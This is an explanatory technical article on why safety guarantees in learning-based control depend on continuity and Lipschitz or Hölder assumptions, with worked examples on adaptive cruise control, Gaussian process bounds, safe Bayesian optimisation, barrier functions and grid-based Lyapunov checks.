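# Continuity and regularity assumptions in safe learning-based control

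## The control problem and what a safety guarantee promises

Control engineering is the design of controllers, which measure what a physical system is doing and act on it so that it behaves as intended. Examples include a thermostat and the software that keeps a drone level. The designer usually works from a mathematical model of the system, but models leave things out, such as the mass of a payload or the way air behaves close to the ground. Learning-based control fills these gaps with data from the system. Safe learning-based control also requires the system to respect its constraints, and stricter versions require this even while the controller is still learning.

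Researchers in this field try to prove that a system meets its safety requirements. Most of their proofs rely on a regularity assumption, which limits how irregular the part of the system unknown to the designer can be. The assumption may limit how fast that part can change from one operating condition to the next, or require it to belong to a stated family of smooth functions. The proof guarantees safety only if the assumption is true.

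### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control is a convenient system on which to fix the vocabulary. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use it as a test case. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment: here the car's speed v and the gap z to the car in front. The *input* u is what the controller can set, here the driving or braking force. The *dynamics* are the rule by which state and input determine how the state changes. The gap changes at the rate v₀ − v, where v₀ is the speed of the car in front, and the speed changes at the rate

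(u − R(v)) / m

where m = 1650 is the mass and R(v) = 0.2 + 10v + 0.5v² is the rolling resistance (the authors drop physical units). The *constraint* is z − 1.8v ≥ 0, so a car travelling at 24 must stay at least 43.2 behind the one ahead. *Feedback* means that the controller computes the input from the measured state. A simple feedback rule here is u = −10(v − 24), which pushes the speed towards 24. It takes no account of the gap, so something else has to enforce the constraint.

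Now suppose the engineer knows the mass of the car but not its resistance. The dynamics then split into a known part and an *unknown component*, R. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), writes the general problem this way, with the next state equal to a nominal model plus an uncertain term learned from data. The split is still standard. *Neural Barriers* (2026) adds to its nominal model an unknown residual that may also drift over time, and *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) says that claims of safety typically rest on a partly known model paired with a learned correction. The known part can also be zero, as in the cruise-control test by Capone and colleagues, where all of the dynamics are learned.

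### Learning the dynamics, or tuning the controller

Instead of learning the dynamics, a designer can learn how to set the controller. Most controllers have a few adjustable numbers, such as the gain of 10 in the rule above, and the designer can search for good values by running trials. The unknown component is then the function that maps these settings to how well the system performs or how close it comes to violating a constraint.

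Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, illustrate this with a cart that balances a pole. They tune only one of the controller's four gains, between −10 and −2. Each trial lasts 30 seconds and yields a single cost, computed from the recorded motion. They deliberately leave out the equations of motion because the method doesn't use them. The physics affects the tuning only through how the cost varies with the gain.

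This makes the learning problem much smaller. According to Stenger and colleagues, there are usually fewer than ten settings to tune and the number of experiments is in the tens, whereas deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training of a neural network) typically needs millions of interactions. However, performance can never exceed what the chosen controller structure allows. The safety question also differs, because someone who learns R(v) can use mechanics to describe the rest of the car, whereas the designer cannot write down an equation of motion that determines the curve of cost against gain, and so has to assume almost everything about its shape.

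### From data to a safe action

Most methods follow the same approach, whichever task they address. The designer collects noisy measurements of the unknown component and adds a regularity assumption, which limits how much the function can vary between the measured points. Together, these give an *error bound*, a computable limit at each input on the distance between the learned model and the true function. Any function within the bound could be the true one, so the controller takes only actions that would be safe for all of them.

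In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) update a set of possible dynamics after each round of data. The set contains all dynamics that stay within the current error bound and every earlier one, so it can shrink but never grow. A smaller set rules out fewer actions, so the system gains freedom as it learns. The method only has to keep the true dynamics in the set, not identify them.

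The idea predates learning-based control. Classical robust control assumes a fixed bound on the unknown dynamics and designs for the worst case within it. Brunke and colleagues note that this usually performs poorly, because a bound loose enough to trust makes the controller very cautious. Data can tighten the bound, and the families of methods below differ mainly in where they use the data.

Predictive control plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first and then plans again. In the tube-based form, the error bound determines a tube around the planned path that the true state cannot leave, and the planner shrinks the constraints by the tube's width. If the planned path obeys the shrunken constraints, the true path obeys the original ones. Prajapat and colleagues also require every plan to end in a set of states already known to be safe, whichever of their candidate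 functions is the true one. They test the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

Control barrier functions work one instant at a time. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and for the car h = z − 1.8v. The controller must keep the rate of change of h at or above −h (the simplest version of the rule), so the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. Inserting the dynamics turns this into a cap on the force:

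u ≤ R(v) + (m/1.8)(h + v₀ − v)

When the margin is zero, the car's speed is 24 and the lead car's is 20, the true resistance is about 528 and the cap is −3,138, so the car must brake at least that hard. If the learned model overstates the resistance by 100, the controller brakes with only 3,038 and the margin goes negative. A robust filter avoids this by using the lowest plausible resistance in the formula. Capone and colleagues do the equivalent with a lower bound on the rate of change of h, and apply the permitted input closest to the ordinary controller's choice. When the error bound is too wide for any input to qualify, their algorithm applies the input with the highest plausible rate of change of h and learns from the outcome. In the cruise-control simulation, this happened repeatedly during about the first six of 100 seconds.

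Lyapunov methods address stability, meaning whether the system settles at a desired state. A Lyapunov function is zero at that state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system is sure to return to the desired state. When part of the dynamics is unknown, the designer accepts only states from which the function falls for every version of the unknown part that the error bound allows. Brunke and colleagues describe a method that starts from a safe controller and visits the most uncertain states inside the region, which tightens the error bound there and expands the region.

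Safe Bayesian optimisation applies the recipe to tuning, under the rule that every setting it tries must be safe. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) define safety through functions g(a) of the settings a, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial, with g(a) ≥ 0 meaning safe. The search begins from an *initial safe set*, which may come from a simulation, and it may try a new setting only if the lower edge of the error bound on g is non-negative there. It aims to find the best setting reachable from the initial set through safe trials, which may not be the best overall. Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the method to a real quadrotor.

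### Certain or probable, and always conditional

A *safety guarantee* is a proof that the constraints hold at all times, provided that listed assumptions are true. Brunke and colleagues separate hard constraints, which hold in every case the assumptions allow, from probabilistic ones, which hold with at least a stated probability. (They add a weaker level, at which a penalty merely discourages violations. That is not a guarantee in the present sense.)

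Whether a guarantee can be deterministic or only probabilistic depends largely on the noise. If a sensor can be wrong by at most 0.1, each measurement confines the true value to an interval, which a deterministic proof can use. Gaussian error has no upper limit, so a measurement can be wrong by any amount, and a proof can only show that large errors are improbable.

A probabilistic safety guarantee must also specify whether its probability applies to each step or to the whole run. If each of 1,000 control steps satisfies its constraint with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of a run without any violation is about 37 per cent. The stronger results give a single probability for the whole run. In the work of Prajapat and colleagues, the designer chooses δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true dynamics remain in the set of candidates through every update. If they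 do, the system is safe at all times.

Both kinds of guarantee are conditional, and the conditions can be numerous. The theorem of Capone and colleagues gives safety with probability at least 1 − δ if, among other things:

- the designer knows a limit on how fast the state can change
- some input always satisfies the barrier condition with room to spare
- the noise is independent from one measurement to the next and has light tails
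- the unknown dynamics belong to a particular function space, with a known bound on their size in it
- the car starts strictly inside the safe set, and the controller samples fast enough.

The sampling condition is the easiest to break on purpose. Capone and colleagues ran 100 simulations from different starting points at each of several sampling rates, and they attributed failures at the low rates to the controller gathering too little data to learn the model in time. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover slow sampling. Nor would a failure when the function-space condition is false, but nobody can measure directly whether that condition holds, as they can with the sampling rate. Setting δ to 0.01 makes the car 99 per cent safe only if every item on the list is true. The remaining 1 per cent allows for unlucky noise, not for a false assumption.

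### Gaussian process regression

Many of these methods get both the learned model and its error bound from Gaussian process regression. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies of controller tuning, and all but one used Gaussian process regression.

It starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that says how similar two inputs are. With the usual kernels the similarity falls as the distance between the inputs grows. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the kernel supplies their covariances. Functions whose values differ sharply at similar inputs are improbable under it. Conditioning on measurements then gives, at every input x, a posterior mean μ(x), which serves as the prediction, and a posterior standard deviation σ(x), which serves as the measure of uncertainty:

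μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the vector of measurements, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured input, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. Near the data σ is small, and far from the data it returns to its prior value.

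The formula for the stated uncertainty σ does not contain the measurements y. As long as the kernel stays fixed, σ is therefore the same whether a result matches the prediction or is far from it. The error bound is usually μ(x) ± βσ(x), and the multiplier β has to come from an assumption about the unknown function.

Suppose an engineer is tuning one gain θ of the cruise controller, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let f(θ) be the smallest margin, also rescaled, that the car keeps during a test drive with that gain. The gain is safe if f(θ) ≥ 0. The engineer has run one trial, at θ = 0.30, and measured a margin of 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1. Therefore f(0.30) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the initial safe set contains this one gain.

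To judge the other gains, the engineer might choose the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(θ − θ′)²/2ℓ²), with a length scale ℓ of 0.2 and s = 0.1, and might set β to 2. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications fix β at a rule-of-thumb value such as 2 or 3 instead of deriving it.

| Gain θ | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Lower edge μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
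| 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

On these figures, the engineer may try a gain of 0.35 next but not 0.40, even though the prediction at 0.40 is well above zero. With a length scale ℓ of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the lower edge at 0.35 drops to −0.08, so the engineer may not try that gain either. Both calculations use the same test drive and differ only in the engineer's choice of ℓ.

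## Why finite data cannot certify an untested action

In the cruise-control example, the engineer had tested one gain, 0.30, and the choice of length scale determined whether 0.35 could be tested next. If the engineer assumes no length scale or other limit on how the margin f(θ) varies with the gain, and relies only on the measurements, no number of trials can certify an untested gain.

Premise 1: The data consist of finitely many measurements.

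Premise 2: The untested gain θ* lies at some distance r > 0 from the nearest tested gain.

Premise 3: If nothing restricts the unknown function, some function fits every measurement and is unsafe at θ*.

Premise 4: A safety guarantee has to cover every function that fits the data and satisfies the assumptions.

Conclusion: Without a restriction on the unknown function, no safety guarantee covers θ*.

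Premise 3 is the only one that needs a proof, and a simple construction supplies it.

### A dip between the measurements

Take any function f that fits the measurements and is safe at θ*. Choose a half-width w no larger than r and a depth c greater than f(θ*). Then subtract a triangular dip centred on θ*:

g(θ) = f(θ) − c · max(0, 1 − |θ − θ*|/w)

The dip is zero at every gain w or more from θ*. All the tested gains are at least that far away, so f and g agree on them, and repeating the trials would not distinguish the two. At θ* the dip has its full depth, so g(θ*) = f(θ*) − c, which is negative. Each side of the dip changes by c over a distance w, so g can be steeper than f by at most c/w.

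Suppose f is flat at 1.0, which fits the test drive at 0.30. Adding a dip of depth 1.2 and half-width 0.05, centered at 0.35, lowers the margin there to −0.2. The sides of the dip have a slope of 24. Now suppose the engineer tests 101 gains, spaced 0.01 apart, and measures 1.0 every time. The untested gain 0.355 is still 0.005 from the nearest trial, and a dip of the same depth fits in that gap if its slope is 240. This dip is ten times steeper than the first, so the extra hundred trials help only if the engineer has a reason to rule out a slope of 240.

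In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) treat it as obvious that the designer must restrict the function somehow. They assume a known *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that the function's values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points.

One might hope to salvage a weaker claim, that failure is at least improbable. Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions*, show that this fails too. They consider a system whose operating condition varies at random with an unknown distribution, and which fails when its performance is zero or less. From finitely many exact measurements of performance, the only rigorous upper bound on the probability of failure is 1, because the system might spend all its time inside a dip. A Lipschitz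 constant does not generally improve the bound by itself, unless it excludes failure everywhere. It limits where failures can occur, but how often the system visits those places is a separate matter. To get below 1, Sullivan and colleagues add information about the distribution, such as the average performance. (If the tests were a random sample of later operating conditions, ordinary statistics would apply, and conformal methods build on assumptions of this sort. A tuning algorithm that picks its own trials does not produce such a sample.)

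Sullivan and colleagues point out that a restriction on the function is enough only if it constrains the function's values at individual points, which some standard measures of smoothness don't do. Suppose a designer is tuning three gains and limits only the squared slope integrated over all settings. A cone-shaped dip of depth c and radius w has slope c/w throughout a ball of volume (4/3)πw³, so it adds only about (4/3)πc²w to the integral. Shrinking w makes this amount as small as desired while the dip stays just as deep. With a single gain the same limit would work, because the dip would add 2c²/w, which grows as the dip narrows.

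### Continuity gives no distance

Continuity alone cannot certify an untested action, although it is a natural assumption because physical quantities rarely jump. If f is continuous and f(0.30) is positive, then f is positive throughout some neighbourhood of 0.30, but continuity does not determine how large that neighbourhood is. It might reach to 0.40 or end at 0.3001. The dipped function g is continuous for every choice of w, so continuity does not exclude it. Rounding off the corners of the dip makes the function differentiable any number of times, so assuming smoothness does not exclude it either.

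In *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) address this problem for models in which the system moves at random to a new state after each action. They want to bound the probability of eventually reaching a target. Their counterexample repeats the dip indefinitely. In the first stretch of the state space, of width w, the probability of reaching the target follows a triangle wave, and every state further along moves back by w until it lands in that stretch. The probability is therefore a Lipschitz continuous function of the state. Yet for any finite set of samples, one can choose the wave so that every sample returns the value 1, which does not determine the values at the states in between. Grover and colleagues compare this to sampling a signal without knowing its highest frequency, which makes it impossible to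 tell whether the samples are too sparse.

The function in their example is Lipschitz continuous, but this doesn't help because nobody knows the constant. A qualitative assumption places the unknown function in a class, such as the continuous functions or those with some finite Lipschitz constant. A quantitative assumption asserts that a particular number is valid for this function, such as L = 15 for the margin of this car. Only a quantitative assumption lets the controller compute a bound. If L = 15, the margin can fall by at most 0.75 between 0.30 and 0.35, and since it was at least 0.9 at 0.30, the engineer may proceed.

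Once L is fixed, the data determine exactly whether θ* can be certified. Sullivan and colleagues rely on a theorem by McShane: if no two values in a partial list differ by more than L times the distance between their points, then some function on the whole space takes all those values and has the same constant L. So the engineer can pick an unsafe value at θ* and check it against each measurement. If it stays within this bound for every measurement, some function with constant L fits the data and is unsafe at θ*, so no analysis of the same data with the same L could certify θ*.

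Qualitative assumptions can be enough to prove convergence in the long run. Grover and colleagues describe earlier methods that assume some Lipschitz constant exists without knowing its value. These methods raise an internal parameter step by step, and their answers are correct once it passes the true constant, but the user cannot tell how large the error is at any given moment. A safe controller needs an error bound before its next action, so eventual correctness is of little use to it. The distinction between assuming that a bound exists and knowing its value also applies to kernel methods. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call it mostly harmless to assume that the function belongs to the kernel's function space, but a severe limitation to assume a known bound on its norm there.

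Better sampling does not remove the need for a Lipschitz constant. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, compares data collected on a regular grid with data drawn independently at random. The grid leads to a deterministic guarantee and the random draws to one with a stated confidence, but both guarantees depend on a Lipschitz constant to account for the states that the designer never observed.

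### Unique trajectories in continuous time

Proofs about continuous-time systems need regularity for a second reason, even when the designer knows the dynamics completely. A differential equation x′ = F(x) specifies the velocity at each state, and a safety proof must use those velocities to determine where the state will go. This is straightforward only if each starting state has a single trajectory. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) note in *Characterizing Safety* that a continuous F guarantees at least one trajectory but allows several.

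The Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one trajectory, at least for a short time, if F is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that every state has a neighbourhood in which some Lipschitz constant holds. The constant may differ from place to place. The car's rolling resistance, R(v) = 0.2 + 10v + 0.5v², has slope 10 + v, so no single constant covers all speeds, but 50 is enough for speeds up to 40. The theorem requires only that these constants exist, not that anyone knows them, so it guarantees unique trajectories for dynamics with a dip of slope 240 as well as for flat dynamics.

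Uniqueness matters to the usual proof that a system stays in a set. A set is *invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and engineers usually check this with a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) interprets the theorem geometrically as requiring the velocity at each point of the boundary to point into the set or along its edge. For a barrier function h, which is zero on the boundary, the condition is normally that h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explicitly assumes in its statement of the theorem that the system, including its controller, has unique trajectories.

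The standard example of what happens otherwise is

x′ = 2√|x|

For the system ẋ = 2√|x| with safe set x ≤ 0, the velocity at the boundary x = 0 is zero, so it does not point outwards and the boundary condition holds. One trajectory from 0 stays there forever. But x = t² is also a trajectory for t ≥ 0, since its velocity is 2t = 2√(t²), and it leaves the set immediately. The state may also stay at 0 for ten seconds and then leave. Starting well inside the set doesn't prevent this, because from x = −1 the state follows −(1 − t)², reaches the boundary after one second, and may then leave the set. The velocity at the boundary is zero in all these cases, so it cannot be used to predict whether the state will leave.

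The problem arises because the slope of the square root becomes infinite at 0. If F were Lipschitz near 0 with constant L, and F(0) = 0, the speed at a distance d from the boundary would be at most Ld. A state approaching the boundary would then slow down in proportion to the distance left and never reach it.

Malisoff (2018), in *Infinitesimal Characterizations for Strong Invariance and Monotonicity for Non-Lipschitz Control Systems*, distinguishes *strong* invariance, where all trajectories stay in the set, from *weak* invariance, where at least one does. The set x ≤ 0 above is only weakly invariant, so an engineer who can't choose the trajectory can't rely on the system staying in the set. Malisoff also gives an example of the opposite error. The velocity points towards 0 at unit speed everywhere except at 0, where it can take any value between −1 and 1. The set containing only 0 fails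 the boundary test because some of the velocities allowed there point out of the set, yet no trajectory can leave it.

Even with regular dynamics, a designer can create the problem by choosing a bad barrier function. Konda and colleagues take a state that moves left at constant speed, x′ = −1, and describe the set x ≥ 0 by h = x³. Because h has zero slope at x = 0, h′ = −3x² is zero at the boundary, and the condition holds even though the state crosses it. As a function of h, this rate is −3h^(2/3), whose slope is infinite at h = 0, as in the square-root example.

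Local Lipschitz continuity is sufficient for these arguments but not necessary. If h′ is instead required to be strictly positive on the boundary, a trajectory that touches the boundary must turn back, whether or not trajectories are unique. Konda and colleagues also give a finer condition, which in effect depends on how long a state would take to leave the boundary. For x′ = 2√|x|, the time from 0 to 1 is the integral of 1/(2√x), which is 1. For x′ = Lx, it is the integral of 1/(Lx), which is infinite, so the state never leaves. Some functions that are not Lipschitz, such as those that behave like x·ln x near zero, also satisfy this condition. The issue does not arise in discrete time, because the dynamics give the next state directly.

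### Finite spaces, known formulas and priors

In a system with finitely many states and actions, a continuity assumption can hold trivially without helping to predict the result of an untested action. Grover and colleagues observe that such systems satisfy their assumptions if the distance between any two different states is set to 1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so two of them never differ by more than 1, and the Lipschitz constant 1 is always valid. But with this distance and constant, knowing the value at one state doesn't narrow down the value at any other. For example, a machine with four on/off valves has 16 settings, and after 15 safe trials the last setting could still burst a pipe. Testing it would complete the data, but the engineer needs to know whether the setting is safe before running that test. This requires another reason to think that settings resemble each other, for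 example that two of the valves are interchangeable.

A known formula is a more serious alternative. If the engineer is sure that resistance has the form a + bv + cv², then three exact measurements at different speeds determine it at all speeds. Measurements of 150.2, 400.2 and 750.2 at speeds of 10, 20 and 30 imply a resistance of 1,200.2 at 40, well outside the tested range. Even with an error of up to 1 in each measurement, the prediction is off by at most 7. The formula also rules out a triangular dip, since no quadratic has one. But the engineer now relies on the formula instead of the Lipschitz constant, and these three measurements cannot confirm it. Adding 0.1(v − 10)(v − 20)(v − 30) to the resistance changes none of them and raises the value at 40 by 600, so the engineer has to assume that no such term exists. In mechanics, assuming a formula is often better than assuming smoothness,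 because people have independent grounds for believing the formula.

A prior distribution over functions, such as a Gaussian process, can express the belief that narrow dips are possible but improbable, but it still requires an assumption about which functions are typical. After the single test drive at 0.30, the posterior probability that the gain 0.35 is unsafe depends heavily on the length scale chosen for the prior. It is about 0.01 per cent with a length scale of 0.2, about 3 per cent with 0.1, and about 23 per cent with 0.05.

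The meaning of the probability also changes. Fiedler and colleagues stress that in safe Bayesian optimisation the true function is fixed but unknown, and that chance enters through the measurement noise. A posterior probability of 0.01 per cent is instead an average over imaginary cars whose margins follow the prior, so it applies to the one car on the test track only if the prior describes that car well.

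### The first trial

A regularity assumption extends knowledge from tested actions to their neighbours, so even the strongest Lipschitz assumption certifies nothing before the first trial. A margin of −1 at every gain has a Lipschitz constant of 0, yet every gain is unsafe. Safe Bayesian optimisation therefore normally requires an initial safe set in addition to its regularity assumption. For a moving system, the equivalent is a controller known to keep the system safe, since a state that is harmless now may make a later violation unavoidable.

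Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the general point bluntly: without prior knowledge, safe exploration is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any control policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their own requirement is less strict than a constraint at every moment. It limits the expected total cost of each episode, an episode being one run of fixed length. Even so, they need two pieces of prior knowledge. The designer must have a prior model μ, a kernel k and a bound B on the size of the model's error, measured in the kernel's norm. And at least one policy must satisfy the cost limit, with some room to spare, for every dynamics function f within

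|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ B√k(z, z)

at each combination z of state and action.

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this bound limits the function's values before there are any data. Suppose a simulator of the cruise controller predicts a margin of 1.5 at a gain of 0.30, with B = 1 and k(z, z) = 1. The true margin is then at least 0.5, and the first trial is safe. If the simulator had predicted 0.8, the bound would allow a margin of −0.2, and the engineer would have no permitted first trial. Vignola and colleagues do not specify the source of the prior model, which may be a simulator or a set of old recordings, and B covers its mismatch with the real system. If the mismatch is larger than B, the first trial can be unsafe, before the algorithm has collected any measurements that might reveal the mismatch.

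## Lipschitz and Hölder continuity

The simplest number with which a designer can certify an untested action is a Lipschitz constant, L. In symbols, the assumption about the unknown function f is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every two inputs x and x′, where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. On a graph, lines of slope L and −L through any point of the curve form two wedges, one to the left and one to the right, and the curve never leaves them. If L is valid, so is every larger number. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, call the smallest valid number the best Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. A designer doesn't need to know it exactly, because any number above it also keeps a safety proof correct, although a number far above it makes the controller very cautious.

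*Hölder continuity* adds an exponent α, greater than 0 and at most 1:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)^α

With α = 1, the Hölder condition is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller exponent permits much larger changes over short distances. If L = 5, a Lipschitz function can change by at most 0.05 over a distance of 0.01, but a Hölder function with α = 1/2 can change by up to 0.5.

Both are special cases of the condition |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ω(d(x, x′)), where the *modulus of continuity* ω is a continuous, nondecreasing function with ω(0) = 0. A designer can choose ω to fit what is known. For example, a designer who believes that a margin changes by at most 5 per unit of gain and never by more than 0.8 in total can use ω(r) = min(5r, 0.8).

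These conditions do not require a function to be differentiable. For example, if a motor delivers the commanded force only up to a limit, its response has a corner at that limit. The delivered force never changes by more than the commanded force does, so the response has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Water leaves a tank at a speed proportional to the square root of its depth. The square root is not Lipschitz, because its slope becomes infinite at 0, but it is Hölder continuous with α = 1/2 and constant 1, because |√x − √x′| ≤ √|x − x′|. A designer who knows that the depth never drops below 0.01 can use a Lipschitz constant of 5, the largest slope of √x on that range.

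A function with a jump is neither Lipschitz nor Hölder continuous, and it has no other modulus of continuity. For example, if a margin is 1 for gains below 0.5 and −1 above, it changes by 2 over arbitrarily small distances. A robot's foot hitting the ground can cause such a jump.

### From one reading to a safe set

Suppose a trial at x gives the reading y, with an error of at most E. Then f(x) is at least y − E. The Lipschitz condition says that f(x′) is at least f(x) − L · d(x, x′). Together they give a lower bound at every untested x′:

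f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′)

The engineer tuning the cruise controller measured a margin of 1.0 at a gain of 0.30, with an error of at most 0.1. The margin there is therefore at least 0.9, and this lower bound falls by L per unit of gain on either side. If L = 5, the bound reaches zero at a distance of 0.9/5 = 0.18, so the engineer may try any gain from 0.12 to 0.48. If L = 10, the distance is 0.09 and the range is 0.21 to 0.39. With a Hölder condition of constant 5 and exponent 1/2, the distance is 0.18², or about 0.03.

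Fiedler and colleagues build their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), on this bound. Let h be the lowest acceptable value of f, which is 0 in the example, and let S₀ be the initial safe set. After a trial at x_{t−1} with reading y_{t−1}, LoSBO enlarges the safe set by the rule

S_t = S_{t−1} ∪ {x : y_{t−1} − E − L · d(x_{t−1}, x) ≥ h}

and chooses its next trial from S_t.

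The safety proof is an induction on t. The settings in S₀ are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every setting in S_{t−1} is safe, and take any x in S_t. If x was already in S_{t−1}, it is safe. If the rule has just added it, then

f(x) ≥ f(x_{t−1}) − L · d(x_{t−1}, x) ≥ y_{t−1} − E − L · d(x_{t−1}, x) ≥ h

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, the second is the noise bound and the third is the rule itself. Every setting in S_t is therefore safe, which gives a deterministic guarantee that no trial violates the constraint if L and E are valid. The same proof works for any modulus of continuity if ω(d) replaces L · d. It also works if the noise bound varies with time or with the setting.

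LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose which safe setting to try. This is the main difference from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt also subtracts L times the distance, but from the lower edge of the Gaussian process error bound, μ − βσ, instead of from y − E. It therefore needs a valid β as well as a valid L. In LoSBO, a badly chosen β or kernel can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe.

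However, SafeOpt's proof of exploration does not apply to LoSBO, because that proof depends on how the model and the safety rule interact. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some pathological functions, though they encountered none in their simulations.

An L that is valid but too large also slows exploration. Suppose the readings are exact and the margin falls towards zero at a steady slope s. When the margin is m, the true safety boundary is m/s away and the rule permits a step of m/L, so each trial can cover a fraction s/L of the remaining distance. If the true slope is 2 and L = 5, each trial covers 40 per cent, and two trials cover more than half the original distance. With L = 20, each trial covers 10 per cent, and passing the halfway point takes seven. Noise stops the search short of the boundary, because with E = 0.1 a reading of 0.1 or less certifies no new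 gain.

### Set-membership identification and kinky inference

The bound is much older than LoSBO. Control engineers know it mainly from *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* (Milanese and Novara, 2004), which used it to build models from data. The usual approach was to choose a functional form, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and fit its parameters. Milanese and Novara objected that finding a suitable form takes time and still gives an approximation whose error is hard to evaluate. They also distrusted statistical assumptions about the noise, which are hard to test. They instead assumed a bound γ on the gradient and a known bound on the noise in each measurement.

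They call the set of functions that satisfy both limits and fit the data the *feasible systems set*. At any input, the lowest value that these functions can take is the highest of the lower bounds from the individual measurements, and the highest value is the lowest of the upper bounds:

floor(x) = max over i of (yᵢ − E − L · d(x, xᵢ))

ceiling(x) = min over i of (yᵢ + E + L · d(x, xᵢ))

Here L is Milanese and Novara's γ, and E is their noise limit when it is the same for every measurement. They proved that these bounds are the tightest possible.

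The feasible set also provides a limited check on the assumptions. Suppose the engineer reads margins of 1.0 and 0.2 at two gains that are 0.1 apart. With E = 0.1, the true margins differ by at least 0.6, so the slope between them is at least 6. No function with L = 5 fits, so the feasible set is empty and either L or E must be wrong. A non-empty set doesn't confirm the assumptions because, as Milanese and Novara stress, future data may still contradict them. They tested the method on a water heater, a mechanical system with a limited input, and a vehicle with controlled suspension.

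In 2014 Jan-Peter Calliess extended the approach to Hölder continuous functions under the name *kinky inference*. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (Calliess, 2017) sets out the general version. At each input, the method predicts the midpoint between floor and ceiling, and half the gap between them is the error bound. If the constant is valid, this midpoint has the smallest worst-case error of any prediction. The designer can also set limits on the function's values, such as requiring that a resistance is never negative. The calculation needs only basic arithmetic and comparisons, and Calliess argues that a simple embedded processor could do it.

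Kinky inference also lets the designer choose any distance, including one that is zero between different inputs. If a car's resistance depends on its speed but not on the gap ahead, the designer can define the distance between two states as the difference in speed alone. A measurement at one gap then applies equally at every other gap. The same method covers Hölder continuity, because a Hölder function with exponent α is a Lipschitz function for the distance d^α.

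Predictive control can use the gap between the floor and ceiling functions directly as its model uncertainty. *Convergence guarantees for adaptive model predictive control with kinky inference* (2023) does so for a system without random disturbances and assumes that the designer knows the Hölder constant and exponent. Current work on barrier functions and safe exploration also assumes a known Lipschitz constant.

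### Checking a grid instead of every state

A Lipschitz constant can also extend a calculation from finitely many states to all the states between them. A Lyapunov function v must decrease at every step from every state in a region, but a computer can't check infinitely many states one by one. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, check a grid of states and require a larger decrease than the theory needs.

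Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. The required extra fall follows from tracing how a small shift in the state affects v:

- The controller has Lipschitz constant L_π, so a shift of τ in the state changes the input by at most L_π τ. State and input together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ, if distance means the sum of the changes in each coordinate.
- The dynamics have constant L_f, so the next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
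- The function v has constant L_v, so its value at the next state changes by at most L_v L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its value at the present state by at most L_v τ.

The fall in v can therefore differ between a state and its nearest grid point by at most

(L_v L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v) τ

If v decreases by more than this amount at every grid point in the region, it decreases at every state in the region. With L_v = 2, L_f = 1.5, L_π = 3 and τ = 0.01, v must decrease by more than 0.14 at each grid point. Because the dynamics are uncertain, Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the test to the upper end of the error bound on the next value of v, and the conclusion holds with the probability that this bound is valid. In simulation, they used the method to improve a neural-network controller for an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during training.

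The constants multiply, so overestimating one enlarges the whole margin. A finer grid reduces the margin but takes more computation. No finite grid can certify the states right next to the goal, where v is already below 0.14 and cannot fall by that much without becoming negative. The designer has to cover those states by other means. Berkenkamp and colleagues start by assuming a controller that stabilises the system in some small region around the goal.

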